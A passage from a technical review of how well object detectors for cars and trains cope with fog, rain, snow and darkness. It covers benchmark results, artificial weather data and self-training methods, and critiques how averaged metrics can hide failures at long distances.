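| Clear | 36.4% | 100% |
| About 600 m | 30.2% | 83% |
| About 300 m | 25.1% | 69% |
| About 150 m | 18.7% | 51% |

These AP values are stricter than AP50 because they average the results over required overlaps from 50% to 95%. The fog was added artificially to clear images that were already labelled, so the labels still include objects that the fog hides. The drop in AP therefore comes both from objects that the network failed to recognise and from objects that nobody could have seen.

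On real images from BDD100K, the losses looked much smaller. A detector trained on clear weather kept 99% of its AP on images tagged as rainy and 85% on snowy ones, while one trained on daytime images kept 72% at night. The 99% is weak evidence that detectors cope with rain, because so many of the rainy images show only wet roads.

ACDC reported worse results two years later because it used images chosen for their intense weather. It tested a segmentation network trained on clear-weather Cityscapes images. The overlap between predicted and true areas averaged 38% over the 19 classes. It was 43% for people, 26% for pavements and only 44% even for the sky. Sakaridis and colleagues concluded that high performance requires labelled bad-weather images.

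### Current detectors on the road

In November 2026, Mahin and colleagues published a test of five detectors: three versions of the fast detector YOLO, Faster R-CNN, and DETR, which uses a transformer (a network that relates all parts of the image to each other). All five were trained only on clear daytime images from BDD100K and then tested unchanged on ACDC. The largest loss was 62.9% of the clear-weather AP50, at night. DETR did worst on average over the four conditions, keeping 69% of its clear-weather score.

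These two numbers suggest that bad weather by day harmed detection much less than darkness did. If both are averages over the classes and the four conditions have equal weight, the detector that lost 62.9% at night still kept at least 79% on average in fog, rain and snow. Otherwise its overall average would have been below DETR's.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Part of the drop in performance must come from the move from American to Swiss streets and to another camera, which would make a detector worse in sunshine too. The rain set has 1,661 images, although ACDC has only 1,000 labelled rainy images, and the labels for half of those are not public. DETR's poor result may be partly due to its training, since all five detectors used the same learning rate, ten times the one that Bätz and colleagues chose for a related detector. Performance fell most for buses and least for cars, but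 the result for buses in fog is based on 23 buses.

Gohari and colleagues also tested larger models, and used the same car and cameras throughout. They compared YOLOv8 with Co-DETR, a large transformer, and with SAM3, a very large pretrained model that searches an image for objects named in a text prompt. None of the three was trained on their images. The table gives the strict AP in per cent for two of the four routes.

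| Route and condition | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | SAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus, good light | 41.7 | 60.5 | 49.6 |
| Campus, fog | 36.7 | 68.7 | 68.9 |
| Campus, rain | 38.8 | 57.6 | 55.3 |
| Campus, snow | 30.9 | 52.1 | 55.6 |
| Highway, direct sunlight | 34.9 | 54.6 | 50.1 |
| Highway, fog | 16.8 | 42.8 | 55.7 |
| Highway, rain | 19.5 | 47.2 | 43.5 |
| Highway, snow | 25.7 | 53.3 | 48.4 |
| Highway, no light | 12.9 | 25.6 | 26.8 |

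On the campus, both large models scored higher in fog than in good light, SAM3 by 19 points. The likeliest explanation is that fog removed the difficult objects from the test, because annotators labelled only what they could identify. Chance may also have contributed. Each cell of the table is based on 30 images with about 127 objects, and even a simple percentage from that many objects has a margin of error of up to 9 points. The scenes also differed between recordings.

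YOLOv8 scored about half as high in highway fog as in direct sunlight, while SAM3 scored slightly higher in the fog. Both models were scored against the same labels, so the objects that YOLOv8 missed were still recognisable in the image. They looked unfamiliar to YOLOv8, but enough information remained in the image for models with broader training to detect them. Gohari and colleagues consider models as large as SAM3 too slow to run in a vehicle.

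In averages over all four routes, the type of weather made little difference by day. YOLOv8 scored 35% in direct sunlight, 33% in fog, 37% in rain and 35% in snow. Its score fell to 25% without light. Co-DETR fell from 60% in direct sunlight to 31% without light, and SAM3 from 59% to 45%. The authors consider even SAM3's overall average of 56% insufficient for safety-critical driving.

The results in *Beyond Boundaries* have a similar order, although its detectors had already adapted to ACDC with unlabelled images. Its own method, with a medium-sized network, scored 51% in fog, 48% in snow, 32% in rain and 23% at night. The four groups of images show different places and traffic, and objects hidden by fog may also be missing from the labels, so these scores don't show that fog is harmless and rain dangerous.

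Heavy rain remains difficult even for detectors built on large pretrained models. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) tested a detector that was based on DINOv2, a large vision model, and trained on Cityscapes. The detector scored a strict AP of 19.1% on the real rain images in ACDC and an AP50 of 61.3% on clear Cityscapes images. AP50 is the more lenient score, so the difference between the two numbers overstates the loss.

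None of these results is split by distance. The closest substitute is an object's size in the image, and the best figures by size come from railways.

### What the rail benchmarks measure instead

None of the rail sets in the table comes with detection results for fog, rain or snow. RAIL-BENCH includes several weather conditions but groups its scores by object size and how much of the object is hidden. The "easy" group contains objects of at least 50 × 50 pixels that are less than a quarter hidden. The "moderate" group goes down to 30 × 30 pixels, and the "hard" group includes everything. For the train camera in the earlier example, a person drops out of the easy group at about 145 m and out of the moderate group at about 240 m.

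The best detector in the benchmark, a transformer further trained on railway images, had a strict AP of 39.6% in the easy group, 30.4% in the moderate group and 20.8% in the hard group. The hard group includes all the easy objects, so the score for distant objects alone must be lower than 20.8%. These scores are a baseline without any loss of contrast from fog.

A recent European project released eight annotated scenes from Deutsche Bahn and the French railway SNCF (Neumaier, Köppel and colleagues, 2026, *D7.6*). The French scenes include raindrops on the lens and other effects of rain. However, SNCF had labelled them by a different scheme, so the project evaluated only the German images and did not measure the effect of rain.

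On the new images, a detector trained on everyday photographs scored an AP of 34.5% for people. After further training on OSDaR23, it scored 28.1%, although both sets show German railways. For trains, the score rose from zero to 2.7%. Neumaier and colleagues note that the trains in the new images look visibly different from those in OSDaR23. If another set of recordings from the same country can change the results this much, comparing a clear rail set with a rainy one would give weak evidence about the effect of rain. Testers would need clear and rainy images from the same line, with the same cameras and labels.

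### Which errors come first

When conditions differ strongly from the training images, detectors mostly fail by missing objects, which is the more dangerous kind of error. *VFM⁴SDG* (2026) reports this pattern from tests in combined conditions such as rain at night.

Detectors first lose small and distant objects, which fog and snowflakes hide most easily. Consistent with this, the same detector in the early benchmark kept a much smaller share of its score on the street scenes with many small objects than on the simpler photographs. The amount of change in an image is a poor predictor of how much detection worsens. Michaelis and colleagues found that fog changes almost every pixel but leaves local structure intact, whereas noise in a few scattered pixels can hurt a detector far more.

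A train's software can also fail to detect the rails, and then it cannot determine whether a detected person is on the track or next to it. It is hard to learn from RAIL-BENCH how often this happens in snow, because a long snow-covered stretch could be left out of the test. Annotators continued a rail through a hidden stretch only if they could reliably infer its position, and otherwise excluded the area. The benchmark's main rail score is also lenient at a distance, because it always tolerates an error of at least 5 pixels. In the example camera, 5 pixels at 860 m correspond to more than half a metre, over a third of the track's width.

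An object that the network still recognises may fail to trigger an alarm if its confidence value drops. If a detector gives a pedestrian a confidence of 0.8 in clear air and 0.3 in fog, a vehicle that reacts only above 0.5 will not react in the fog. AP may stay the same, because it depends on the order of the detections and not on their absolute confidence, and the order does not change if all values fall together.

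*AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding missing people from the air, sets the confidence cut-off once on clean images and keeps it for all 28 conditions. Gohari and colleagues also used a fixed cut-off, 0.5, so a loss of confidence lowers their AP values. Most AP results do not include this effect.

Confidence can also be too high. Mahin and colleagues grouped the detections by confidence and checked whether, for example, about 80% of those with a confidence near 0.8 were correct. The YOLO detectors had the smallest mismatch between confidence and accuracy. This check is useful for judging reported objects, but it leaves out missed objects because they have no box and so no confidence value.

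Flakes, drops and reflections can also cause false alarms, but the studies above do not count these separately, and their images would not be well suited to doing so. Gohari and colleagues, for instance, picked images with at least one road user wherever they could. Hours of footage of empty track in snowfall would be more informative and would need hardly any labelling, because every alarm would be false.

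### How a good average can mislead

Suppose a test contains 1,000 people, of whom 900 are within 150 m of the camera and the other 100 are farther away. In clear air, a detector finds 95% of the near group and 60% of the far group, or 915 people in total. In fog, it finds 90% of the near group and none of the far group, or 810 in total. If it raises no false alarms, its average precision (AP) equals the share of people it finds, so AP falls from 91.5% to 81%. The drop is only 10.5 percentage points, even though the detector no longer finds anyone beyond 150 m.

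The labelling problem makes this worse. If the annotators also could not see the 100 distant people in the fog, the test includes only the other 900 and the AP is 90%. This detector might be adequate for a car that stops within 83 m, but it would fail completely for a train that needs 860 m, even though the AP fell by only 1.5 points.

Averaging over classes also distorts the results. Mahin and colleagues give cars, buses, trucks and people equal weight, so the 23 buses in fog count as much as the 2,134 cars. Missing five more buses can lower a detector's average by about 5 points, while missing five more of the 238 people lowers it by only about half a point.

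AP can also be too strict for this purpose. A person 860 m away is 4 to 5 pixels wide in the example camera. If the detector's box is two pixels too far to one side, it overlaps the true box by less than 40%, and AP50 counts the detection as both a missed person and a false alarm. Those two pixels are 22 cm on the track, and the train should brake either way.

Tagiew's plot of detection distance against false alarms avoids these distortions if testers draw a separate curve for each level of visibility. They would also need to know where the obstacles were without relying on the foggy image, for instance by placing dummies at measured distances along the track.

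## Can artificial rain, snow and fog replace real bad-weather images?

Testers can take a clear image that annotators have already labelled, add fog, rain or snow by computer, and keep the labels, so they still know where every obstacle is. Developers can make training images in the same way, in any number and at any visibility. The four main methods differ in cost and in how much of the weather they reproduce.

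### Filters

A filter changes pixel values by a fixed rule, regardless of distance. A basic fog filter mixes every pixel with the same share of light grey. A basic rain filter draws bright lines at random positions and may blur or darken the picture a little. Image libraries such as Albumentations include filters like these, and developers can apply them during training with almost no extra computation.

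If the grey makes up half of every pixel, every object keeps half its contrast. In real fog with a visibility of 200 m, only objects about 46 m away keep half their contrast. An object at 20 m keeps 74% and one at 200 m keeps 5%. The filter therefore makes near objects too hard to see and distant objects, which trains need to detect, much too easy to see.

### Rendering fog and rain from depth

Physics-based rendering avoids this error by giving each pixel its own distance. The best-known early example is Foggy Cityscapes. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool created it by applying the fog equation to German street scenes, several years before they published ACDC. *From Fog to Failure* (2025) reports that Foggy Cityscapes has 20,550 images and that the depth data were incomplete.

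Newer programs estimate depth from the photograph itself. Clear2Fog, the program behind *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, starts from a clear daytime image J with brightness values from 0 to 1, its labels and a chosen visibility V in metres:

1. Compute the extinction coefficient, β = ln(20)/V.
2. Run a depth-estimation network on J to get a distance d(x) for every pixel x.
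3. Choose the airlight A. Take a candidate from the pixels more than 1,000 m away, which are usually sky, and compute its brightness as 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B. If the result lies outside the range from 0.6374 to 0.8555, move it to the nearer limit. Use this one value for red, green and blue.
4. Compute the transmission, t(x) = exp(−βd(x)).
5. Set each pixel to I(x) = J(x)·t(x) + A(1 − t(x)).
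6. Save I with the labels of J.

Step 3 keeps the fog grey. Without it, the fog would take on the blue of the clear sky, as it does in some older datasets. The two limits come from more than 2,000 real foggy images in Seeing Through Fog and ACDC.

Early artificial rain was simpler. According to *Clear Roads, Clear Vision* (2025), a survey of programs that remove weather from pictures, many datasets consisted of clean photographs with computer-generated streaks laid over them. Some used a mask to simulate drops on the lens. NYU-Rain and RainCityscapes also used scene depth, which let NYU-Rain include the veil that distant rain produces.

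The CascadeRS program in *Rain Beyond Streaks* adds wet ground to its artificial rain. One network estimates depth and another marks the road and pavement. The program then mirrors the scene onto the ground, blurs the reflection vertically and blends it in. It adds puddles with random outlines and ripples, applies the fog equation, and then draws streaks in ten layers, with long bright ones in front and short faint ones behind. When the researchers added these effects one after another, the reflections lowered the scores of segmentation networks much more than the puddles did. Artificial rain images with only streaks therefore omit much of what makes rain difficult for these networks.

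### Simulated railways

A simulator builds the whole scene in a game engine, so it can record the exact class and distance of every pixel. *SynDRA* (D'Amico, Nesti and colleagues, 2025) uses four railway landscapes of 4 by 4 km, created in Unreal Engine 5. The railway and road routes come from OpenStreetMap and the terrain from a Bavarian map service. A virtual train with two cameras runs through each landscape in both directions, in sunshine at three times of day, in rain and in fog. This gives 48 clear sequences and 32 in rain or fog. The label images are the same in all weathers, so they also mark whatever the fog hides.

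D'Amico and colleagues trained two segmentation networks on real images from RailSem19, with and without 200 simulated ones. The simulated images clearly improved the results when there were 15 or 25 real images, but made little difference when there were 50. They also helped with the easier task of marking only the train's own track, as long as there were fewer than about 2,000 real images.

All 200 simulated images showed sunny mornings, so these experiments did not test simulated weather, which D'Amico and colleagues left to future work. The dataset is also of limited use for detecting obstacles. SynDRA's project page, *Synthetic Dataset for Railway Applications*, provides only segmentation labels and announces a version with corrected lighting and labels. The virtual cameras produce images 1,920 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, so a person at the train's stopping distance of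 860 m would be 2 pixels tall.

### Generative models

A generative model learns from many videos what rain, snow and fog look like and then paints a new version of a scene. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, used a driving-world model, a video generator that NVIDIA had trained on millions of driving clips. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw the labelled lane lines, road edges, signs and 3D boxes of a real drive into an empty video, as the car's camera would see them.
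2. Let a language model rewrite the description of the scene for rain, snow, fog or another time of day.
3. Generate a video that fits both the drawing and the new description.
4. Let a vision-language model look for faults such as vanishing objects, and discard the video if it finds any.

The old labels still apply if the generator follows the drawing. The generator creates everything the drawing leaves out, such as the colour of a car or the texture of the road. The language model changes only the weather or time of day, which can lead to odd combinations. In one example, it turned a night drive past palm trees into a snowy one and kept the palm trees.

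Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RealWeather*, start from the clear video itself, which preserves more of its appearance. To train their generator, they needed pairs of videos showing the same drive in clear and in bad weather. They made these pairs from real bad-weather videos. An image editor removed the weather from the first frame, and a second model carried the change through the remaining frames. The generator then learned to turn the cleaned video back into the real one. It can produce lying snow, spray from tyres, and wipers and drops on the windscreen.

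This took 7,000 videos of real bad weather. Generators thus need the same kind of images that they are supposed to save developers from collecting, and such footage is scarce. Because ACDC contains only still images, *AutoAWG* (2026) turns each one into a 45-frame training video by cropping it more and more tightly around the point where the road vanishes. Snowflakes in such a video grow larger along with the rest of the scene instead of falling.

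### Artificial obstacles on real tracks

Railways lack images of both obstacles and bad weather, so most artificial rail data begin with an inserted obstacle. The *FishyRails* test set, described earlier, has objects pasted into single images. *OSDaR-AR* (2026) inserts a virtual person, rock, fallen tree, cow, horse or Indian elephant into the camera images and lidar data of three real sequences from Hamburg. This gives 1,800 frames but only 18 combinations of object and place.

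For *SynRailObs*, Guo and Rambach (2025) pasted obstacles into images of tracks in real weather. They took 10,000 obstacle-free track images from online videos of train journeys in China, Vietnam, Italy, Switzerland and Spain, in sunshine, rain and snow. They cut people, animals, vehicles and rocks out of both public photographs and generated images, scaled them to fit their position on the track and adjusted their colours to the background. They also pasted in random polygons with random textures to represent unforeseen obstacles.

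They tested the trained detectors with real objects on an 80 m test site in Chengdu, which has machines that produce rain and smog. The table gives AP50 in per cent.

| Condition | RT-DETR | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5-s | NanoDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 63.7 | 59.1 | 58.7 | 59.2 |
| Rain | 53.9 | 49.7 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| Fog | 46.8 | 40.9 | 38.9 | 36.1 |
| Dark | 34.1 | 29.1 | 31.8 | 30.7 |

The detectors kept 84 to 89% of their normal score in rain and 61 to 73% in fog. Guo and Rambach suspect that the detectors did worse in fog because the training backgrounds included too few foggy scenes. That is plausible, but fog also removes contrast that no training can restore. The study doesn't report how dense the fog was, so the two causes can't be separated. It also didn't test a detector trained on real obstacle images or one trained only on sunny backgrounds, so it can't show how much the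 rainy and snowy backgrounds contributed.

The background comes from a rainy day, but the pasted obstacle comes from another photograph and has no rain in front of it. Adjusting the colours raised the AP from 58.3% to 62.1% in a separate comparison, but it does not make a distant object paler than a near one. Guo and Rambach mention remaining errors in shadows, lighting and scale.

RT-DETR also did worse at longer distances, falling from 74.2% for obstacles within 15 m to 48.1% for those at 60 to 75 m. In a second test, the detectors classified whole 15-second videos by majority vote and were right more than 90% of the time, but a train at 120 km/h covers 500 m in 15 seconds.

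*RailSyn* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part method for generating images that a real collection lacks. The first part compares the positions of real and artificial images in the feature space of a large vision-language model to find thinly covered regions. Near these regions, the researchers found three typical faults in an older set of artificial images: confused railway backgrounds, objects in implausible places and outlines that were too sharp. The second part generates railway scenes, plans where an object could lie and what it would touch, and blends the object into the scene.

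Hao and colleagues trained nine detectors on 398 real images and tested them on 102 others. Adding up to 500 generated images raised the strict AP of every detector by 1.9 to 4.9 points, with an average of 3.0. These gains use whichever of five amounts of generated images worked best for each detector, which favours the generated images. With all 500 added, the average gain is 2.2 points. YOLO12 gained 4.9 points with 100 generated images but lost 1.6 with 400, which suggests that chance plays a large part with so few test images.

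Another of their comparisons makes the source of the gain uncertain. For DEIM, a transformer-based detector, 500 RailSyn images raised AP50 from 72.0% to 77.1%, but 500 random everyday photographs unrelated to railways instead raised it to 76.4%. YOLO11 did benefit specifically from the RailSyn images, gaining 4.7 points with them and losing 4.0 with the everyday photographs.

### Why RailSyn's weather result does not measure robustness

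RailSyn also has a weather branch, which generated 200 bad-weather images while keeping the layout and labels. On the clean validation images, DEIM reached an AP50 of 73.1% when Hao and colleagues added these images to the 398 real ones, and 72.6% when they used filters instead.

Weather images apparently did not harm detection in clear weather, but a clean test contains no fog and so can't show whether they help there. Two detectors that both find 73% of obstacles in clear air would get the same result in this test even if one found 60% in fog and the other 20%. The half-point difference is also tiny, since finding one more obstacle would change the share found by about a point if each of the 102 images contains one obstacle.

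The weather images seem to have contributed little, even in clear weather. In the main experiment, 200 ordinary RailSyn images raised the same detector's AP50 to 78.2%. To measure robustness, Hao and colleagues would have to test the same detectors on real railway images taken in rain, snow and fog, and report results for each level of visibility.

### Tests on real fog and rain

Such tests exist for road vehicles. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* trained Faster R-CNN on 270,000 images from the Waymo Open Dataset, a large American driving dataset, using either the clear originals or versions with artificial fog. It then tested the detector on real fog images from Seeing Through Fog. In further runs, it also trained on some of those real images.

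| Training images | AP on real fog |
|---|---|
| Clear only | 6.5% |
| Artificial fog, visibility 150 m | 6.3% |
| Artificial fog, visibility 50 to 300 m | 5.9% |
| Real fog only | 25.5% |
| Artificial fog (150 m), then real fog | 24.5% |
| Artificial fog (50 to 300 m), then real fog | 24.9% |
| The same two, with faster learning on real fog | 25.7% and 26.1% |

The artificial fog did not help by itself, while training on about 800 real foggy images raised the score to nearly four times the clear-weather detector's. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of real fog, because the real training images came from the same dataset as the test images, so the detector also learned about that dataset's streets, camera and labelling style. The test sets also differ. The scores in the first three rows are for all 1,140 foggy images, while the others are for only the roughly 15% that the researchers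 had set aside for testing.

Training on artificial fog before real fog made the detector slightly worse at the usual learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network. With a rate ten times higher, the detector improved by 0.1 to 0.6 points. The researchers chose that rate by comparing results on the test images, so the gain is less certain than it looks. They also did not train the clear-weather detector further on real fog, so the gain may come from the many extra street scenes rather than the artificial fog in them.

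In a separate experiment with KITTI, a German driving dataset of only about 7,500 images, training on artificial fog before real fog gave 25.9 to 27.9%, compared with 25.5% for training on real fog alone. One possible reason is that German streets look more like the test images from northern Europe, but the results varied by more than a percentage point between training runs.

*Rain Beyond Streaks* reports that artificial rain helped segmentation networks find the road in real rain, but did not clearly help an object detector find people or vehicles. When artificially rainy images made up 30% of the training set, the overlap between predicted and true road areas in real ACDC rain rose by 10 points for one segmentation network and 19 for another. For pavements, it rose by 13 and 23 points. The object detector did not improve consistently, even with a rainy copy of the entire training set added.

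Ren and colleagues obtained the most favourable results for object detection. They trained a 3D box detector on 2,000 or 20,000 real clips, with and without an equal number of generated clips in each round of training. The test clips and the real training clips came from the same company's vehicles but from different drives. The score is a version of AP, in per cent, that tolerates errors in distance.

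| Training clips | All conditions | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 real | 29.9 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 28.5 |
| 2,000 real, plus generated | 33.7 | 32.3 | 30.8 | 32.1 |
| 20,000 real | 45.9 | 43.2 | 41.8 | 44.8 |
| 20,000 real, plus generated | 48.9 | 46.8 | 44.2 | 47.8 |

With 2,000 real clips, the generated ones added 4.3 points in fog and 3.8 over all conditions, so most of the benefit seems to come from more varied training in general rather than from the weather. Increasing the real clips to 20,000, without specially selecting them for fog, added 15.3 points in fog. Adding generated clips to this larger set still raised the fog score by 2.4 points, so the two kinds of data complement each other. With six cameras instead of one, the score in fog rose only from 32.0% to 32.8% with the smaller of two amounts of generated video, and fell to 31.7% with the larger.

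The same study is one of the few to compare generated video with simple filters on real bad weather, though only for detecting lane lines. In fog, the F1 score, also used in the anomaly detection study, was 0.524 without artificial weather, 0.551 with filters and 0.572 with the same amount of generated video. In rain, the scores were 0.458, 0.483 and 0.506. Filters thus achieved roughly half the gain of generated video with very little computing. None of these three road studies gives separate results for snow.

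### How the errors in artificial weather matter

Estimated depth is often wrong, and the errors do more harm when they vary across an image than when they are uniform. Depth Pro, the network in Clear2Fog, was off by 15% on average in a test on distances up to 120 m. If every distance in an image is 15% too long, fog meant to have 150 m visibility looks like fog with 130 m visibility, which is still realistic. Marigold-DC, a method that fills in lidar measurements, had an average error of only 5%, but it placed the sky 40 to 50 m away. In fog with 150 m visibility, the sky would then keep about 40% of its original colour.

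For trains, the main danger is that a depth network merges a small obstacle with its background. Suppose a person stands 400 m away in front of trees at 600 m, and the network places both at 600 m. At a visibility of 1,000 m, the person should keep 30% of their contrast but keeps only 17%. Simulators avoid this error because they store the true distances. But better depth alone would probably not close the gap between artificial and real fog. Detectors trained on Multifog KITTI, an older set made with different methods for depth and airlight, also scored no higher on real fog than detectors trained on clear images, with both at 6.0%.

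Real fog is also uneven, while the algorithm above spreads it uniformly. In uniform fog, a farther object always loses more contrast than a nearer one. In patchy fog, a bank may hide a car at 80 m while a building next to it in the image, 200 m away, is still visible. Some programs add random variations in density to imitate this. The mixed set in the Waymo experiment varied the density only between scenes, not within them, and it did no better on real fog than the uniform set. In tests on artificial fog, however, three quarters of the mixed set gave about the same results as the whole uniform set.

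The rendered images also have too little noise. A real camera adds noise after the light has crossed the fog, but step 5 of the algorithm shrinks the clear photograph's noise together with its contrast. At a visibility of 200 m, the object in the earlier example differs from its background by 5 grey levels at a distance of 200 m. Real noise in a bright, foggy pixel can be about 2 levels, but if the clear photograph had the same noise, the algorithm would reduce it to 0.1. A network could then learn to use faint differences that noise would hide in a real image. Developers can correct this by adding noise at the end. Sharp shadows from the sunny original are harder to remove, and Clear2Fog lists them as a remaining problem.

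Many rain datasets lack wet surfaces and drops on the lens. CascadeRS adds the wet surfaces but not the drops, which are common in ACDC. This may explain why its images resembled another collection of real rain images more closely than ACDC's. *When Color-Space Decoupling Meets Diffusion for Adverse-Weather Image Restoration* (2025) uses a set of 29,750 image pairs to train programs that clean up images. The set includes lens drops, puddles and glare, each at five strengths. Engineers can also produce real drops easily by mounting two cameras side by side, spraying water on one lens and using the other camera's image for labelling.

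Generative models can produce all these effects but may also change the objects. If a generator erases a person but the label stays, training penalises the network for failing to detect a person who is no longer in the image. An invented obstacle is more dangerous, because it has no label and the network learns to treat it as background. Ning and colleagues measured how well lane markings, people and vehicles in the generated video overlapped with those in the original. Training the generator with a reward for overlap raised the average from 0.54 to 0.69. Some of the remaining mismatch may come from the network that marks the objects, but 0.69 is too low to reuse the original labels without a further check.

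Ren and colleagues' automatic filter discarded 3% of the videos. It checks for obvious faults, so it may miss changes to a small obstacle. Their videos are 1,280 pixels wide, so with the example train camera's field of view, a person 860 m away would be 5 pixels tall and little more than one pixel wide. A generator could easily paint over such a small figure without anyone noticing. Rendering from depth is safer in this respect because it changes brightness but never draws or deletes an object.

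Even correct labels can be misleading in dense fog. Clear2Fog keeps all bounding boxes at every visibility down to 50 m. At that visibility, a difference of 100 grey levels shrinks to a quarter of a level at a distance of 100 m, but a car there is still labelled. The network can then only learn to predict the car from its surroundings. Developers could remove or down-weight training labels for objects whose remaining contrast is below the noise, but they should keep such labels in the test data to measure how much the fog has hidden.

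Testing a detector on the same artificial weather it was trained on is perhaps the most misleading practice. On Clear2Fog's artificial fog with 150 m visibility, training with artificial fog raised the AP from 26.4% to 31.9%, but on real fog the same training lowered it slightly. The detector had learned to cope with the program's fog, so a test on that fog alone would have made the training look successful.

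Training on artificial images that people find more realistic does not help detectors much. Twenty-two people compared fog images from Clear2Fog and Multifog KITTI, and preferred Clear2Fog in 93% of 440 judgements. But when both sets used the same depth network, detectors trained on Multifog KITTI and then on real fog had a slightly higher average score than those trained on Clear2Fog and then on real fog, though the difference was within the variation between runs.

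Artificial weather can still be useful as a stress test, since testers can change the amount of rain and keep everything else the same. But the result depends on the program that generates the rain. *Rain Beyond Streaks* applied several such programs to the same street scenes and compared the scores of segmentation networks with their scores on real rain images from ACDC. One older program lowered the scores much more than real rain did, while two others barely lowered them. CascadeRS lowered them about as much as real rain for one network, but more for the other two. A network that passes such a test may therefore still fail in real rain.

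### When artificial images help most

Artificial images help most when developers have few real ones and when the scenes and cameras resemble those the system will be used with. The number of real images at which artificial ones stop helping varies. SynDRA's simulated images stopped making a clear difference to segmentation at about 50 real images, while NVIDIA's generated videos still helped when there were 20,000 real clips from the same vehicles.

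Real bad-weather images are still needed for the last stage of training. The study with the clearest comparison found no benefit from artificial fog alone. When training on real fog followed, the value of the artificial fog depended on how the detector learned from the real images. A developer with a small budget should therefore start by collecting several hundred varied real images and trying filters, which cost almost nothing. Generated video is worth the effort only if it improves results on real bad weather more than filters do.

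For railways, the best use may be to combine inserted obstacles with rendered fog. Developers could insert a rock or a person into an image of a clear track at a known distance, then apply the fog equation so that the obstacle fades correctly with its surroundings. By repeating this at many distances and visibilities, they could estimate where a detector begins to fail. They could then check the estimate with dummies at a few of those distances in real fog.

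## Which other training methods make a detector more robust?

Developers can also improve a detector without adding artificial weather to its training images. How much they can gain depends on how much accuracy the detector loses in bad weather. In the ACDC tests by Mahin and colleagues, unmodified detectors lost at most 3% of their clear-weather AP50 in fog, but 19 to 35% in rain and 16 to 24% in snow. On such images, a method that adds little in fog may still be valuable in rain.

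### Perturbing images and mixing styles

The simplest methods are meant for conditions for which no images exist. During training, a program randomly changes the contrast, colour, noise or blur of each clear image and keeps the labels. Colour and fine texture then predict the labels less reliably, so the network learns to rely more on shapes.

Style mixing makes similar changes inside the network. The first layers turn an image into feature maps that mark things such as edges and patches of colour. Each map f has a mean μ and a spread σ, which depend strongly on lighting and contrast. The program replaces them with values μ′ and σ′ from another image, or with random ones:

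f′ = σ′ · (f − μ)/σ + μ′

This changes the style of the scene but not its layout. It roughly imitates fog, which also reduces contrast and adds brightness, but it affects near and distant objects equally, as a basic fog filter does. Other methods split the image into waves of different frequencies and alter their strength. *FOUND* (2025) uses one of these methods and reports that accuracy also rose in clear weather.

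In *VFM4SDG*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested six perturbation methods on the same detector, Co-DETR. They trained every version on 19,395 clear daytime images and tested it on other clear images and on four conditions absent from the training set. The benchmark's rain and some of its fog are artificial. The table gives the AP50 in per cent for the unmodified detector, the perturbation methods with the best and worst averages, and a method that uses the large vision model DINOv3.

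| Version | Clear day | Fog by day | Rain at dusk | Rain at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 68.1 | 43.4 | 40.8 | 18.3 |
| With NP (best of six) | 68.3 | 44.6 | 47.7 | 23.1 |
| With OA-DG (worst of six) | 66.7 | 42.1 | 40.7 | 17.8 |
| With DINOv3 | 71.0 | 47.4 | 50.7 | 29.0 |

NP, which perturbs the statistics of the early feature maps, added 6.9 points in rain at dusk but only 1.2 in fog. Across all six methods, the change ranged from −1.3 to +1.8 points in fog and from −1.4 to +0.3 in clear weather. Perturbation is worth trying because it needs no new images and almost no extra computation, but it will probably help little in fog.

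### Self-training on unlabelled images

Domain adaptation uses real images of the new conditions, but without labels. This saves most of the work, since labelling one ACDC image took 3.3 hours. An early approach trains a second network to tell from the detector's features whether an image is clear or foggy, and trains the detector to prevent this, so that its features carry little information about the weather. *Adversarial Attacked Teacher for Unsupervised Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2024) reports that one such method from 2018 raised the AP50 on the artificial fog of Foggy Cityscapes from 18.4% to 27.6%, compared with 43.5% for training on labelled foggy images.

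The most common approach today is self-training with a "mean teacher". Lavoie, Mahmoud and Waslander (2025), in *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a detector on labelled clear images and make two copies, a teacher and a student.
2. Give the teacher a foggy image with light changes, such as cropping or flipping. Keep the boxes whose confidence exceeds a threshold, and use them as labels.
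3. Train the student on a heavily altered version of the same image, for example blurred, grey or partly covered, with the teacher's labels. Also train it on labelled clear images.
4. Move the teacher's weights θ̄ slightly towards the student's weights θ: θ̄ ← αθ̄ + (1 − α)θ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with further images.

With α = 0.999, the teacher is roughly an average of the last 1,000 versions of the student, which evens out errors from single images. The student can become better than the teacher because it is trained to find the same objects in harder versions of the images the teacher labelled.

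However, the student's training treats everything without a label as background. Suppose the foggy images show 700 people nearby and 300 far away. The teacher detects 90% of the near group and 10% of the far group with high confidence, so the student receives 630 labels for near people and 30 for distant ones. Training then penalises the student for detecting the other 270 distant people.

If the distant people all look alike to the network and a fraction q of them have labels, the usual training error for a confidence p is

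L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This is smallest at p = q, so the student learns to give distant people a confidence of about 0.1. As the teacher moves towards the student, the teacher's confidence falls too. With a threshold of 0.3, the teacher would eventually label none of the distant people, q would drop to zero, and the student would learn to stop detecting them.

The labelled clear images counteract this, because distant people are labelled in them. But fog makes the whole image pale, so the network can learn to treat distant people differently in fog and in clear air. Shrinking a nearby person to create a distant one does not solve the problem either, because the small figure keeps the strong contrast of a nearby object.

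Lowering the confidence threshold labels more of the people who are far away but also adds more false labels. In *FogTTA*, Abedi, Wu and colleagues (2026) found 0.3 to be the best compromise for their detector. The right value depends on how well a detector's confidence matches its accuracy, which can change with the weather. Mahin and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a common detector in adaptation studies, and measured an average mismatch of 0.20 in clear weather and 0.24 to 0.28 in the four ACDC conditions.

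As with labelling by hand, video can help label objects that stay in place. Once the teacher model detects a rock, software can calculate where the rock was in earlier frames and label it there too.

### Large pretrained models

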